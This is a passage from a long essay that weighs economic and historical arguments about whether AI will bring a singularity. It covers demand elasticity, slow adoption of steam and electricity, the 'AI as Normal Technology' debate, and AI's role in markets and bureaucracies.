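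Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If it is above one, people spend more on computing as it gets cheaper, and its share of the economy grows. If it is below one, the share shrinks. Only a value very close to one keeps the economy growing at about 3% a year, and Quiggin called this a knife-edge. He thought the true value was a little above one.

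Over a few decades, the outcome changes gradually as the elasticity moves from just below 1 to just above it. When the price of computing falls by a factor of a thousand, total spending on it rises fourfold if the elasticity is 1.2 and falls to a quarter if it is 0.8. A fourfold rise would be a major change for an industry that starts at 5% of the economy, but most of the economy would still be outside that industry.

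Quiggin's *Singularity draft review* (2005) adds the example of the book he was reviewing, which took six weeks to reach him by post from the United States. It would have taken about as long to reach his great-grandfather, yet anyone with an internet connection could download shelves of books within minutes. Quiggin thought the singularity was still best treated as science fiction, but he would not rule out unprecedented growth and considered even a small chance of it worth planning for.

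A reader of the 2005 post objected that the elasticity is a symptom rather than a cause. If computers can take over practically everything, they will, and the measured elasticity will be high. The main difficulty with using past values is that they reflect what computing could do at the time. Demand could rise sharply once the same money buys computing that can do a competent engineer's work.

Quiggin reissued the argument in October 2026, in *The Singularity has been postponed*, and again in November under its original title. In the new introduction he applies it to the data-centre boom. AI companies sell their models' work by the token, a small piece of text. The price per token is falling fast, so usage must grow even faster for the companies to earn back what they have spent. Quiggin says nobody can be sure, but he thinks it slightly more likely that AI will transform a few fields, such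 as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected. In that case, society would still benefit greatly, but most of the money invested in data centres would be lost.

### The record in late 2026

The United States has had an AI investment boom, but the use of AI has so far produced little measurable growth. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock-market boom. The increase is small relative to the spending because most of the money goes on imports. Furman describes the signs of productivity gains from AI as "debatable and not large".

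Employment figures are no more dramatic. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) reports 4.0% unemployment and stalled hiring. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month in a labour force of roughly 165 million. Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend.

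These numbers show that no explosion has reached the economy so far, but they are poor evidence about whether one will later. Data centres add to output while companies build them, whether or not anyone finds a profitable use for them. Companies may blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, and a firm that stops hiring does not appear in the count.

Growth figures could also be modest at this stage even if the strong claim is right. At an elasticity of 0.5, and with workers free to move, automating the first tenth of all tasks raises output by about 23%. Spread over twenty years, that is about 1% a year, which statisticians could easily confuse with an ordinary boom. Going from 90% to 99% automated would multiply output by a hundred. The calm of 2026 is therefore consistent with the strong claim but is not evidence for it, and national statistics might give little warning of a later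 acceleration.

More useful evidence would come from industries that use AI but don't build it, where data-centre construction hardly affects the figures. Nordhaus found no broad acceleration in these industries up to 2014. If productivity growth now rose together in banking, health care and construction, the tasks people still do would be a weaker bottleneck than in the pessimistic rows of the table. If it rose only in software, that would fit the pattern Quiggin expects.

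## What historians of technology find about the pace of change

Many historians of technology would have expected little economic change by 2026, even if AI could already do most of the economy's work. Their central objection to the singularity is that it tracks inventions, which change society only when people use them, and often only after people have rebuilt a good deal around them. With steam and electricity, the rebuilding took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same pattern, while *AI 2027* predicts that it won't.

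### Invention and use

In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the British historian David Edgerton argues that most histories of technology are histories of invention, which date each technology to when it was new. A history of what people used has a different timeline. Histories usually place the steam engine in the eighteenth century, but steam power mattered far more in 1900 than in 1800, and the world burned more coal in 2000 than in 1900. People remember the German army of the Second World War for its tanks, yet it had more than a million horses and relied heavily on them to pull guns and supplies.

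Edgerton also distinguishes a technology's use from its importance, because a widely used technology can make little difference if people had a good alternative. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated in 1964 that without railways, American output in 1890 would have been smaller by less than 5%, because boats and wagons could have carried most of the freight.

Charts of milestones like Kurzweil's date each technology by its first appearance. A chart that dated technologies by their widest use would put coal in the present century, and the gaps between milestones might well no longer shrink. But Edgerton's cases do not show that change is always slow. Doctors first treated a patient with penicillin in 1941 and were prescribing it routinely within a decade, which they could do without redesigning their hospitals.

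Vaclav Smil, a Czech-Canadian scientist who writes about the history of energy, objects to treating computer chips as typical of technology. In *Moore's Curse* (2015) he compared the chip industry's doubling every two years with progress in other fields.

| What improved | Yearly improvement | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of transistors on a chip | about 41% | 2 years |
| Speed of travel between continents, 1900 to 1958 | 5.6% | 13 years |
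| Light from a given amount of electricity, indoors, 1881 to 2014 | 2.6% | 27 years |
| American maize yields since 1950 | 2% | 35 years |
| Efficiency of steam turbines in the twentieth century | 1.5% | 47 years |

Airliners have hardly become faster since 1958. Smil's figures are a strong argument against any forecast that assumes food, transport or energy will improve as fast as chips have. They are a weaker argument against MacAskill and Moorhouse, who expect AI to multiply the research effort in those fields, because past rates of improvement reflect how many people worked on the problems. Thermodynamics sets a firmer limit on power stations. The best gas-fired ones already turn more than 60% of their fuel's energy into electricity, so no amount of research could double their efficiency.

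### Electric motors in old factories

The economist Paul David described the most influential example of slow adoption in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories, and their share didn't reach half until around 1920.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long iron shafts under the ceilings. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines. Owners built upwards to keep the shafts short and put the machines that needed the most power closest to the engine. They had to turn a whole shaft even when only a few machines were working. At first, most owners who bought electric motors used them to turn the same shafts, which saved some fuel but left the rest of the factory unchanged.

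The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Without shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with the machines arranged in the order of the work, and a repair to one machine did not stop the others. Managers also had to learn new ways of organising people. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which retells David's case, says that workers gained autonomy and factories needed different hiring and training.

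David found that owners had good reasons to wait. Their old factories still worked, and replacing them just to save on power did not pay. Growing industries switched to electric motors first because they were building new factories anyway. In the 1920s, productivity in American manufacturing grew about five percentage points a year faster than in the previous decade. Statistically, the spread of electric motors accounted for about half of that acceleration.

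The other half had different causes, and the First World War makes the 1910s a poor baseline. The forty-year wait also combined two delays. Power companies had to build generating stations and lines and lower the price of electricity, and manufacturers had to redesign their factories. AI reaches users through the existing internet, so it avoids much of the first delay.

### Whether the delay is getting shorter

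Steam took even longer to raise productivity. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, reports the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam's productivity gains came only after 1830. Until then, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the British economy to affect overall productivity. Crafts estimates that even at its peak, in the 1850s and 1860s, steam added only about 0.4% a year to output per worker.

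Computing also seemed to disappoint at first. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. From about 1995, American productivity growth roughly doubled for a decade. Kishtainy regards the gains from computing as unprecedented in speed and size, and concludes that societies have become better at using new technology.

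The length of each delay depends on when one starts counting. The table gives an early and a late starting point for each technology.

| Technology | Early start | Late start | Clear productivity gains | Delay from each start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Newcomen's engine, 1712 | Watt's patent, 1769 | after 1830 | about 120 or 60 years |
| Electricity | Faraday's generator, 1831 | Edison's power station, 1882 | 1920s | about 90 or 40 years |
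| Computing | first electronic computers, 1940s | microprocessor, 1971 | mid-1990s | about 50 or 25 years |

The delay shrinks on either count. If the shorter delay fell by another third, the gains from AI would arrive about sixteen years after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, in the late 2030s. Three cases cannot support a forecast when their dates are hand-picked, as they are in a list of milestones. Still, the shrinking delay weakens any argument from electrification that AI will need forty years.

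### The belief that technology drives history

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society follows. Kurzweil comes close to it when he describes a curve of technological progress that continues through wars and depressions. Most historians and sociologists of technology reject determinism, because the same invention has different results when people make different choices. Both France and Italy had nuclear power stations in the 1980s. Italians voted against nuclear power after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990, while France still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors.

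The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen add that technological determinism matters even if it is false, because influential people act on it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) applies their remark to AI and gives earlier examples. In 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The warning led to the American bomb, although Germany never made a sustained effort to build one. In the 1990s, American politicians believed the spread of the web was inevitable and beneficial, and they largely exempted web companies from taxes and liability.

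The same essay criticises Senator Bernie Sanders for describing AI in an October 2025 video as a force that acts on society from outside. This criticism is only partly fair. Sanders also called for a 32-hour working week and higher taxes on the rich, so he does think politics can change how AI affects workers.

Employers provide better evidence for Hecht and Allen's point. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than a thousand executives. About 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had made them because of AI they were already using.

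The case against determinism shows that a singularity is not inevitable, but it gives little indication of how fast one would be. Competition can also leave people with few real choices. If an army or a company expects its rivals to adopt AI, it may adopt AI too, even if everyone would prefer to wait. To an observer, it would then look much as if the technology itself determined what people did.

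### Four stages, each with its own limits

Narayanan and Kapoor turned these historical findings into a general account of AI. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so AI could still have very large effects, which they expect to take decades. They separate four stages that AI forecasters tend to treat as one. The programming examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at a World Bank conference.

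| Stage | Example | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of a method | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and computing is expensive |
| Innovation, which turns the method into products | An AI code editor | Products must work reliably where mistakes are costly, and much know-how is unwritten |
| Adoption by individuals and firms | People make simple apps with AI | Users have to learn new habits and find out what can go wrong |
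| Diffusion through society | Software tailored to each person | Firms, laws and professional norms have to change |

The second stage explains why AI can master a game in hours but take decades to learn to drive. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, and its mistakes did no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but the process took more than twenty years because each round had to be safe enough for public roads.

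Hospitals have had the same difficulty with a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor surveyed about fifty uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

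AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, have a related weakness. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, points out that an agent with 70% accuracy may succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or may fail unpredictably on any task. A company can safely hand over work only in the first case, and most tests of agents do not distinguish the two. Narayanan's team found that agents' reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points over roughly two years, while their accuracy rose sharply.

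### Why self-improvement might not remove the limits

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI that does its own research mainly speeds up the development of new methods, which is only the first stage of technological change. Suppose that a new method takes two years to develop, three more to become a product, five to win over its users and twenty to change how firms work. If AI cut the first stage to nothing, the effects would arrive after 28 years instead of 30. The later stages depend on things like trials of new medicines, employees' habits and a profession's rules, which a better model does not change by itself.

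Narayanan made the same argument in September 2026 about Anthropic's chart of how much of its work AI does. He expects that even if AI takes over every task that can be specified, people will keep doing the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks. A company could then automate all its tasks without automating the process that connects them.

This argument is sound as long as the later stages stay slow while AI improves, which the other camp denies. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter they named after their essay, that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI managed to improve itself. In a 2026 talk, Narayanan likewise defended the framework "unless and until" something like self-improvement makes future effects unlike past ones. The historical record therefore supports their thesis most strongly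 for the years before the event that singularity theorists care about.

### The boldest users

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander, Daniel Kokotajlo and their colleagues reply that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, whereas the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, but a doctor can ask a chatbot for a second opinion without any of that. Alexander, himself a doctor, cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. People can instruct a language model much as they would an assistant, so they can fit it into their work without waiting for their institutions.

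On this view, an AI can also matter without spreading widely. *AI 2027* depends on early use by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already know how to use their own models. An official who asked a chatbot how to calculate a country's import tariffs could affect the world economy in a single session, though that session would barely change statistics on hours of use.

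Alexander and his colleagues also reject the idea that self-driving cars reveal a fixed limit. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so they attribute the twenty years that self-driving cars took to AI's inefficiency at learning from experience, which could improve. Their answer is reasonable about learning, but it only partly explains the delay, since companies also had to prove to regulators that their cars were safe.

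Narayanan and Kapoor answered that deployment is different from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new feature overnight, but almost a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, less than 1% of its users chose them on a given day. In an American Medical Association survey for 2024, most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. That is hard to reconcile with Alexander's 76%, and the difference shows how much measured adoption depends on who answers and what counts as use.

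The speed of adoption matters more when AI can be used to cause harm. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI's effects on jobs have so far been those of a normal technology, but he considers its risks abnormal. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded to him in May 2026 that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to slowly adopt AI. The history of electrification is therefore a poor guide to how quickly criminals will use AI, even if it is a good guide to how quickly hospitals will.

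### What the two camps agree on

The two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal at all.

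They disagree about whether a laboratory can build such a system. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect AI to reach that point by automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think the system would have to learn from long experience in the world, no faster than events happen there, so the speed limits would apply to its invention as well as its use. Their position is therefore more consistent than it first appears, but it depends on a claim about how machines learn, which historians cannot settle by studying factories.

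Both camps also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science by itself. Within about a year, AI systems had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture and solved a Millennium Prize problem, so if mathematics counts as science, both camps were far too cautious about AI's abilities. Yet employment and growth in 2026 changed about as little as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. This contrast is good evidence for treating AI's abilities and its effects separately.

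The historical record is weaker evidence about what comes next. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique on LessWrong, argues that AI is not continuous with earlier technologies, even though its first effects may be gradual. The arithmetic of bottlenecks supports this argument, because growth can stay modest until AI does most of the work.

### A billion users and few redesigned firms

More than a billion people now use AI, four years after ChatGPT appeared. No earlier general-purpose technology reached so many people so soon, but the number of users is a poor measure of how much they use it. The Knight essay cites a study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, compared with 20% for personal computers three years after their launch. Yet AI use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Personal computers were also expensive, so people who bought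 one had a reason to use it a lot.

Narayanan said in July 2026 that redesigning workplaces around AI had hardly begun. Most employers have added AI to their existing ways of working, much as a factory owner in 1900 might have connected an electric motor to the old steam-driven shafts.

AI has advanced furthest in programming. Narayanan and Kapoor report a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases. They divide the job into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something a person can answer for. Narayanan estimates that writing was only about a third of the work. If that third becomes eight times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job goes about 1.4 times as fast, which is close to the 30% increase in releases. Even if coding were instant, the job would go only 1.5 times as fast. However,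 the number of releases may understate the gain, since each could contain more than before.

The analogy with electricity is weak in one respect, because AI can help a firm reorganise around it and an electric motor could not. AI can write the software that connects a firm's old systems and guide employees through a new procedure. That could shorten the learning and the technical work, which took years in the past. It would not settle who gives up a job or a budget, so a manager could have an AI draw up a reorganisation in an afternoon and still spend two years getting the staff to accept it. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell attributes the slow use of new technology largely to political struggles over which changes should happen and who should benefit.

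AI companies are the best evidence that reorganisation can be quick. Anthropic says its employees wrote code and documents by hand between 2021 and 2023, copied short pieces of code from chatbots over the next two years, and used agents that write entire files from 2025. But Anthropic is a young company that makes the tool and hires people who are unusually good at using it. It resembles the growing industries in David's history that were building new factories anyway.

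The pace of change in the rest of the economy may therefore depend more on how fast new firms replace old ones than on how fast old firms change. A software company designed around AI can open with ten employees and take customers from its rivals within a year. A new hospital needs a building, licences and nurses, and patients cannot easily go elsewhere while they wait for it to open.

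## The Industrial Revolution as a singularity that already happened

Steam and electricity spread slowly, but by the early twentieth century they had changed human life more than anything since the invention of farming. The statistician Cosma Shalizi thinks this was the singularity. In a blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), he wrote that people call it the Industrial Revolution or the long nineteenth century, and that it was over by the end of 1918. In physics, an event's past light-cone contains everything that could have influenced it. Shalizi's title therefore places the singularity among the causes of the present world, whereas Vinge placed it in the future, beyond a horizon. The comparison captures the depth of the change but fits its speed poorly, and it leaves out the superhuman intelligence central to Good's and Vinge's versions.

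### Shalizi's checklist

Shalizi lists six features that people expect of a singularity and writes "Check" after each to show that the Industrial Revolution had it. He calls the idea a "semi-crank pet notion" and gives no figures, so readers have to test these claims against economic history themselves.

One feature of a singularity is exponential growth of technology that even geniuses cannot extrapolate far ahead. In 1865, for example, the economist William Stanley Jevons calculated that British coal use, then growing by 3.5% a year, would reach about 2.6 billion tons in 1961 if the trend continued. He concluded that growth would have to stop and expected Britain to decline as its coal became more expensive. He was right that growth would stop, and Britain mined only about 190 million tons in 1961. But he had dismissed petroleum as a substitute for coal.

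Economic growth is a weaker match. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that world output per person grew by about 0.5% a year from 1820 to 1870, 1.3% from 1870 to 1913 and almost 3% from 1950 to 1973. All these rates were far above anything before 1800, but the fastest came decades after Shalizi's end date. Shalizi also does not claim that growth became infinite. In a later essay, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), he mocks people who see a rising curve and conclude that it will reach infinity in finite time. This is a fair criticism of careless extrapolation, but not of models that derive the date from a condition researchers can measure, such as returns to research above 1.

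The disorienting change in how people lived fits the singularity model much better. The share of people in England and Wales who lived in towns rose from about a third in 1801 to almost four-fifths in 1911. In most of Asia and Africa, however, the change was far from complete in 1918, when the great majority of people still farmed.

Shalizi's strongest point is that old limits on space and time ended. In the early 1860s, news took about ten days to cross the Atlantic by steamship. From 1866 it took minutes by telegraph cable. The internet has since cut that to a fraction of a second, which matters less to someone waiting for news than the earlier saving of ten days.

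The Industrial Revolution fits the predicted fusion of people with machines only loosely. Factory hands worked at the pace of the machines but went home at the end of the shift, while Kurzweil expects machines to become part of people's bodies and minds. A sympathetic essay, Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro*, applies the claim to whole societies instead, because industry irreversibly tied them to complex machinery. Societies did come to depend on machines in this way, but that is much less than merging with them.

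The last two features are vast, inhuman systems of information-processing and their drive to expand. Shalizi means markets and bureaucracies, which did grow enormously. People who lost their livelihood to a distant market had reason to see it as an alien force. But bureaucracy is thousands of years old, so only its scale was new. The expansion also reversed for a time. World trade fell as a share of output between 1913 and 1950, largely because governments fought wars and raised tariffs.

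Shalizi's list does not include machines that design better machines, though the Industrial Revolution had a related feedback loop. Around 1800, the engineer Henry Maudslay used lathes to cut very accurate screws, which were then used to build more accurate lathes. People still did all the designing, so the speed of human thought limited the speed of the loop. Shalizi's comparison is good evidence that a society can change as deeply as singularity theorists expect without any superhuman mind, but it is not evidence about what would happen if machines took over the designing too. The nineteenth century had the unprecedented break and unforeseeable outcome in Transpolitica's strict definition, but not the superhuman AI or the transition within about a decade.

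### From a finished event to a slow one

The economic historian Brad DeLong (2013) argues in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* that before 1800 an economy worked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning, so historians need about 500 years to see it develop. Since about 1750, economic change has been the main force in the history of each century. In the richest places, few people now farm or make things by hand, and more and more people teach, nurse, entertain or organise one another.

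DeLong's dates do not fit Shalizi's. He divides the transformation into a stage from 1750 to 1870, which opened up the possibilities, and another from 1870 to 2010, which set the pattern for the future. He calls the new world only half-made, because in 2013 just 10% of people lived in countries with an average income above $20,000 a year, and he expects the rest of the transition to take much of this century and the next. This is a convincing case for a great break in history, but not for one that ended in 1918. Hanson's growth modes also conflict with that end date, since in his preferred fit industry only begins to dominate around 2020.

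In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell treats the mechanisation of work, electrification, the computer and AI as stages of a "Slow Singularity" that is still under way. DeLong proposes a similar sequence in *Þe Music to þe Zombie Dance of Human Society Changes Its Key*, where economies based on applied science give way to ones based on mass production, then global value chains and now algorithms.

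The revised version fits the evidence better, including the long delays before steam and electricity produced their benefits. It is also much harder to test, because without an end date any important invention can count as another stage. Even supporters of this version do not draw a sharp line between another stage and a fresh start. Farrell, Gopnik and Evans, for example, write in *The Research We Need to Understand A.I. Is Falling Apart* that AI is bringing "a new revolution".

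A slow singularity also leaves people time to respond. Britain passed its first effective factory law in 1833, decades after the first cotton mills opened, and workers went on to form unions and win the vote. Farrell's version of the singularity involves upheaval without runaway growth, so his comparison is a good guide to AI only if AI leaves institutions time to react.

### How institutions summarise the world

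*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026), which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, gives the fullest version of this argument. It starts from the work of Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics who helped to found AI research. Simon thought that the world is far too complex for people's limited memory, attention and time, so they rarely find the best option. Instead they "satisfice", or settle for one that is good enough.

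Institutions make up for some of these limits. A baker who sees the price of flour rise can use less of it without knowing whether the cause was a drought or a war. A tax office can assess millions of households because they all answer the same few questions on its forms. Simon saw such arrangements as information processors, much like computer programs. In January 1956, he and his colleague Allen Newell wanted to try out an early AI program before their computer arrived. As Shalizi retells the story, they handed cards to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person carried out one part of the program whenever the part above called for it, and together they proved theorems in logic.

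All these arrangements depend on coarse-graining, which means summarizing a complex system by keeping some features and discarding the rest. Macaques do this by exchanging signals of submission, which give the troop a rough consensus about who would beat whom, so no animal has to remember every fight. Societies of millions need impersonal summaries such as prices, census categories and election results.

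Such summaries are "lossy", meaning that nobody can recover the original from them. If everyone in one town earns $30,000, while half the people in another earn $10,000 and half earn $50,000, both towns have the same average income. An official who sees only the average will treat them alike. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) gives a more serious example. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks watched a few key variables that looked stable and paid little attention to the housing market.

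Farrell and Shalizi describe a large language model as a coarse-graining of an enormous body of text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on letters that thousands of people wrote before. In this sense AI is a social technology, a systematic way of organising relations among people, even though the user seems to be dealing only with a machine. William Cullerne Bown objected that a language model can do many things, whereas a market yields a single number and an election picks a winner. Farrell answered that a bureaucracy's categories also serve many purposes. This answers only part of the objection, because a language model can also perform tasks that a census category can't, such as writing a computer program.

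The account does explain one persistent weakness of AI. Developers train statistical models to do well on average, which improves their results in common situations but worsens them in rare ones. A model that gets 99 ordinary cases right and one strange case wrong scores 99%, and its wrong answer may look just as confident as the others.

### Who gains from a summary

A summary that ignores some differences can favour some people over others. Farrell and Shalizi take their example from *Nature's Metropolis*, William Cronon's history of Chicago. In the nineteenth century, the city's merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so buyers could order a standard quality without inspecting it. This made a national grain market possible, and all honest traders benefited. But the grades also allowed the owners of grain elevators, the large storehouses where farmers sold their crops, to profit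 from mixing grain of different quality.

Suppose first-grade wheat may contain up to 2% dirt and sells for $1.00 a bushel, while second-grade wheat sells for 90 cents. One farmer delivers a perfectly clean bushel and gets $1.00. Two others deliver bushels with 3% dirt and get 90 cents each. The elevator owner has paid $2.80. Mixed together, the three bushels contain exactly 2% dirt, so they all sell as first grade, for $3.00. The owner gains 20 cents entirely because of the boundary between the grades, and the farmer whose clean wheat made the gain possible gets none of it.

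Farmers felt that the elevator owners were stealing from them, but they found it hard to organise against something that looked like a technical standard. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to have similar trouble with AI. A grade of wheat has a written definition, but researchers often cannot tell which distinctions a language model leaves out. An applicant who loses a benefit because a model left one out may be unable to explain what went wrong.

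The farmers eventually got help. Illinois took over grain inspection in Chicago in 1871, and in 1877 the Supreme Court upheld the state's power to regulate what elevator owners charged. Farrell and colleagues observe that societies have also restrained other social technologies, such as print with libel laws and banks with deposit insurance, but only after long efforts by people who wanted the restraints.

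### The dispute over bureaucracy

Farrell and Shalizi's main example is government bureaucracy. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) also builds on Simon but reaches a more hopeful conclusion about what AI could do. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or beats 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of mental work.

Human officials can compare only a few options, and they forget things, make mistakes and run out of time. Bullock and colleagues think that AGI could ease all these limits. A government could run one vast system that copies itself to handle many tasks at once, or it could keep its hierarchy of offices and put an AI agent in each. The agents would reduce four difficulties that the sociologist Max Weber saw in modern bureaucracy a century ago, because they would work faster, stay dispassionate, treat similar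 cases alike and cope with increasingly complex law.

Their most persuasive example is American tax enforcement. An automated system often selects people who claim a tax credit for low earners for audit, because their returns are simple enough for its rules. This is partly why Black single mothers face a disproportionate number of audits. A more capable system could allow for unusual circumstances and also examine the complicated returns of the rich. In Farrell and Shalizi's terms, it would replace a very crude summary with a less lossy one.

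Farrell and Shalizi reply that limited brainpower is only one of bureaucracy's problems. Agencies also have to pursue goals that can't be measured on a common scale. The Work Projects Administration, which gave jobs to millions of Americans during the Depression, had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed right away. The table shows four invented plans for such an agency, with scores out of 100.

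| Plan | Immediate help | Stimulus to the economy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 |
| B | 75 | 70 |
| C | 30 | 100 |
| D | 60 | 50 |

Software can reject plan D, because plan B is better on both goals. To choose among the others, it needs a weight w for immediate help, so that it can find the plan with the highest value of

w × help + (1 − w) × stimulus

Plan C comes out best if w is below 0.4, plan B if w is between 0.4 and about 0.67, and plan A if w is higher. People can't find the right value of w by collecting more data about the plans, because w expresses how much they think today's unemployed should count relative to the wider economy. Farrell and Shalizi quote the computer scientist Ben Recht, who wrote that "you can't optimize a trade-off".

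Bullock and colleagues could answer that people would still set the weights, since they expect officials to direct AI agents and make sure the goals are right. A very capable planner might also ease the conflict by finding a fifth plan that beats plan B on both goals. But neither reply fully answers Farrell and Shalizi's argument, because weights do not come only from the top. A caseworker who can spend the afternoon on one difficult family or on ten easy ones faces a trade-off for which no legislature has set a weight. Officials at every level reinterpret their goals as they go and adjust to one another's decisions.

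This is a strong argument that AI cannot take the politics out of administration, but a weaker one that AI would handle such choices worse than people do. Farrell and Shalizi themselves point out that language models are not optimisers. A model can weigh a hard case in words, much as a caseworker would. They object that nobody has a general way to measure whether the model weighed it well, but nobody has one for the caseworker either.

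Responsibility is a clearer difference. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that bureaucracy needs officials who can act on a professional morality. Bullock and colleagues concede that nobody can punish an AI as they would a person, and warn that AGI could concentrate control among very few people.

Farrell and Shalizi doubt that leaders would gain as much control as feared. China's leaders have rewarded provincial officials for economic growth, and the officials have learned to manipulate the statistics. If the leaders relied on reports from language models instead, officials could slant the documents that the models use. Authoritarian governments also suppress the open dissent that an AI system would need as training data to predict unrest.

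Better information may not change what an agency does. In a trial that Bullock and colleagues describe, a model identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still followed up slowly and inconsistently, because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings.

Farrell and Shalizi do expect AI to help with some kinds of coordination. The branches of the American armed forces use such different terms that the Defense Department runs a programme to standardise them, and language models are very good at translating between jargons. But sometimes two branches use different words because they work differently, and a smooth translation would hide that difference until an operation went wrong.

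*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) supports a more serious objection to the comparison with older institutions. It argues that states have served their citizens largely because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Nineteenth-century markets and bureaucracies depended on people, who could strike, resign or refuse an order. A government that relied on AI would need its citizens less. Farrell and Shalizi could answer that AI will not replace officials wholesale, but citizens could lose much of their bargaining power well before AI did all the work.

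### Intelligence explosions as social events

Simon's card-holding family worked as a single thinking machine. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) applies a similar idea to the whole history of intelligence. The usual definition of an intelligence explosion, also used in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), is close to Good's. Evans and colleagues think that each earlier explosion instead created a new, larger group that could think together, without upgrading individual brains.

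In their account, the intelligence of primates grew with the size of their groups. Language then let each generation build on what the last one knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored knowledge in institutions. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy, so the accounting system was in effect more intelligent than he was. In his introduction to Shalizi's *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, DeLong similarly calls the store of knowledge people have built up since 3000 BC the real superintelligence, and language models a fast way to access it.

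Evans and colleagues expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, and they find early signs of it inside single models. Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, often wrote out their reasoning like a conversation in which several people question and correct one another. By strengthening this pattern, they showed that it accounts for the models' advantage on hard problems. Models also produce more of it when developers reward them only for correct answers.

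These results are good evidence that disagreement helps reasoning, but weaker evidence that a model contains a society. People in a real group have separate experiences and can catch errors that the others share, whereas all the voices in a model come from the same training.

The theory also has little bearing on speed. Language and writing took thousands of years to transform human life, while Good's explosion is fast by definition, but an explosion that took a social form could still be fast. An AI company's many artificial researchers could divide up the work and check one another's results, and that society could drive recursive self-improvement. The returns formula is the same whether one mind or many do the research.

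Evans and colleagues therefore have a good case against the idea of a lone machine that outgrows everyone by thinking in isolation. They go too far when they object that fear of a "monolithic singularity" leads to policies against a technology that may never exist. A rule that required companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, for example, would apply equally well to a laboratory of cooperating agents.

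### Whether a summary can do research

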